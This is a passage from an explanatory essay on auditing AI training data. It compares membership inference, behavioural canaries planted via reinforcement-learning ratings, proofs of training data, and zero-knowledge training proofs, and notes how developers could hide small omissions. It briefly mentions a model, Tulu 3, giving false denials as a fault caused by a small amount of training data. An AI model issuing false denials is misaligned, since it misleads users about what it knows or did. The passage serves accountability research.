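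On the scientific papers, perplexity alone detected only 4.2%. Niu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data may be easier to detect because the model is trained on it repeatedly. But they trained their models on the medical records twice and on the synthetic texts ten times, so repetition cannot be the only factor.

A flagged document is more likely to be a true match if it was already likely to be in the training data. At the rates for scientific papers, about 94% of flagged documents would be true matches if half of those tested were in the training data, but only about 14% would be if one in a hundred were. A negative result is even weaker evidence, since the test misses more than four in five of the papers the model was trained on.

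The test is much better at detecting the use of a collection than at identifying individual papers, because weak signals from many papers add up. When half of the papers in a collection came from the training data, the test detected about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. When it was used to identify individual papers, with false positives limited to 10% of the papers flagged, it found fewer than one in ten of those used in training. A publisher might therefore be able to show that a developer had used its journals, but not which articles.

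The guarantee against false accusations holds only if the outside documents are comparable. In the medical test, Niu and colleagues put too many long answers in the comparison group, and in some cases the share of wrong accusations rose above the intended 10%. Differences in publication date can also cause false accusations. For a closed model, the safest outside documents are those published after its release, but the model may predict them poorly because they describe new events. An older book could then look like training data merely because it is old.

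The method also depends partly on the developer. The auditor needs the probability of each token, which some companies don't reveal, and some documents known to have been in the training data. Niu and colleagues suggest that an auditor could get the documents from the developer, or guess that widely used public texts were included.

### Planting a signal

An auditor can also plant something distinctive and check whether it shows up in the model's behaviour, rather than look for traces of ordinary text. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) presents such a test for checking many providers' promise to business customers that they will not train on the documents those customers upload.

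The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker and asks questions about them. When an answer has an odd feature, such as a particular string of emojis, the auditor rates it highly. If the provider uses the documents and ratings in reinforcement learning, the model should become slightly more likely to produce the emojis when it sees the marker. Later, the auditor shows the model new documents with and without the marker and measures

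s = average of [log p(emojis | marker) − log p(emojis | no marker)]

Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models to answer questions about documents, and they trained half of them in ways that broke the promise. Planted examples made up 1% of the training data. The test correctly flagged 67% of the models whose training broke the promise (with an uncertainty range of 33% to 77%) and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The typical effect was tiny. A score of 0.08 means that the marker made the emojis about 8% more likely, which only shows up as an average over many documents. The final model kept only about a fifth of the signal found in the program that learned to imitate the ratings.

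Planting random strings of text and checking whether the model remembered them worked little better than guessing. Reinforcement learning can change how a model responds without making it memorise documents, so a test for memorisation can miss this kind of training.

A real audit would be harder. Reinforcement learning datasets often contain tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, so an auditor would need to plant hundreds or thousands of conversations to make up 1% of the data, and these would have to get past the provider's filters. The signal vanished when planted conversations made up less than 0.1% of the data. Chen and colleagues also set their threshold using 50 models trained in keeping with the promise, whereas an auditor of a commercial service usually has only one model. Comparing the planted marker with similar markers that nobody had planted might partly make up for this.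 Even a clear positive result would show only that the provider had trained on this kind of data, not that it had used any particular customer's document.

### Checking a record of the training

The developer could also help to prove its own claim. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a "proof of training data". The developer keeps a record containing the data in the order the model saw it, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A verifier then checks whether that data really could have produced those weights:

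1. The developer commits in advance to a random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. This stops it from secretly starting with a model that has already learned something else.
2. The verifier picks some stretches of training, starts from the checkpoint before each one, repeats the training on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
3. For other stretches, the verifier uses a cheaper test based on the fact that models briefly overfit to examples they have just seen. If the model really trained on the listed examples, it should predict them unusually well at the next checkpoint.

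In experiments with small language models, these checks caught many kinds of false record, including all attacks on similar schemes known at the time. The prediction test resembles membership inference, with the big advantage that the verifier can examine the model soon after it was trained on the text, before later training weakens the effect.

A small lie is hard to catch. Suppose a record has 1,000 stretches and the developer hid some extra data in ten of them. A verifier who reruns 30 stretches at random has only about a 26% chance of picking one of the ten. To raise that to 95%, the verifier would have to rerun about 260, more than a quarter of the training. The test that takes less computation does not solve this problem, since the listed examples may all be genuine while the extra ones are missing from the list. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could get away with adding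 a small amount of data. A small amount may be enough to cause some faults, such as Tulu 3's false denials.

Repeating the training also may not produce exactly the same model, because different processors round numbers slightly differently and these differences grow over many steps. The verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, and a dishonest developer could hide small changes within it. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh addressed this by having the developer record some of its rounding decisions for the verifier to copy. They reproduced training exactly on three types of graphics processor, for models of up to 117 million weights.

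Cryptography may eventually let a developer prove that it followed the recorded training procedure without showing anyone the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that does this for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to produce the proof for each training step, which is far too slow for a large language model. Such a proof would also show only that the model was trained on a particular dataset, so somebody would still have to examine the dataset to find out what was in it.

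These methods differ most in whether they can rule out missing data.

| Method | Can it show that data was used? | Can it show that nothing was left out? |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Only on the developer's word | No |
| Membership inference | Yes, with a known error rate; better for collections than single documents | No |
| Behavioural canaries | Yes, for a kind of data that the auditor has marked | No |
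| Proof of training data | Yes, for data in the record | Partly; it can catch large omissions but may miss small ones |

An author checking whether a developer used a particular book needs only the middle column. A safety auditor usually needs the last column, because a developer with something to hide would omit the worst data from the files it handed over.

Even a complete and accurate record covers only the training run the developer declares. The developer could fine-tune the model afterwards and release that version instead. To catch this, someone has to compare the weights on the developer's servers with the last checkpoint in the record. Customers who use the model over the internet cannot do that, but an evaluator working inside the company could, if the developer allowed it.
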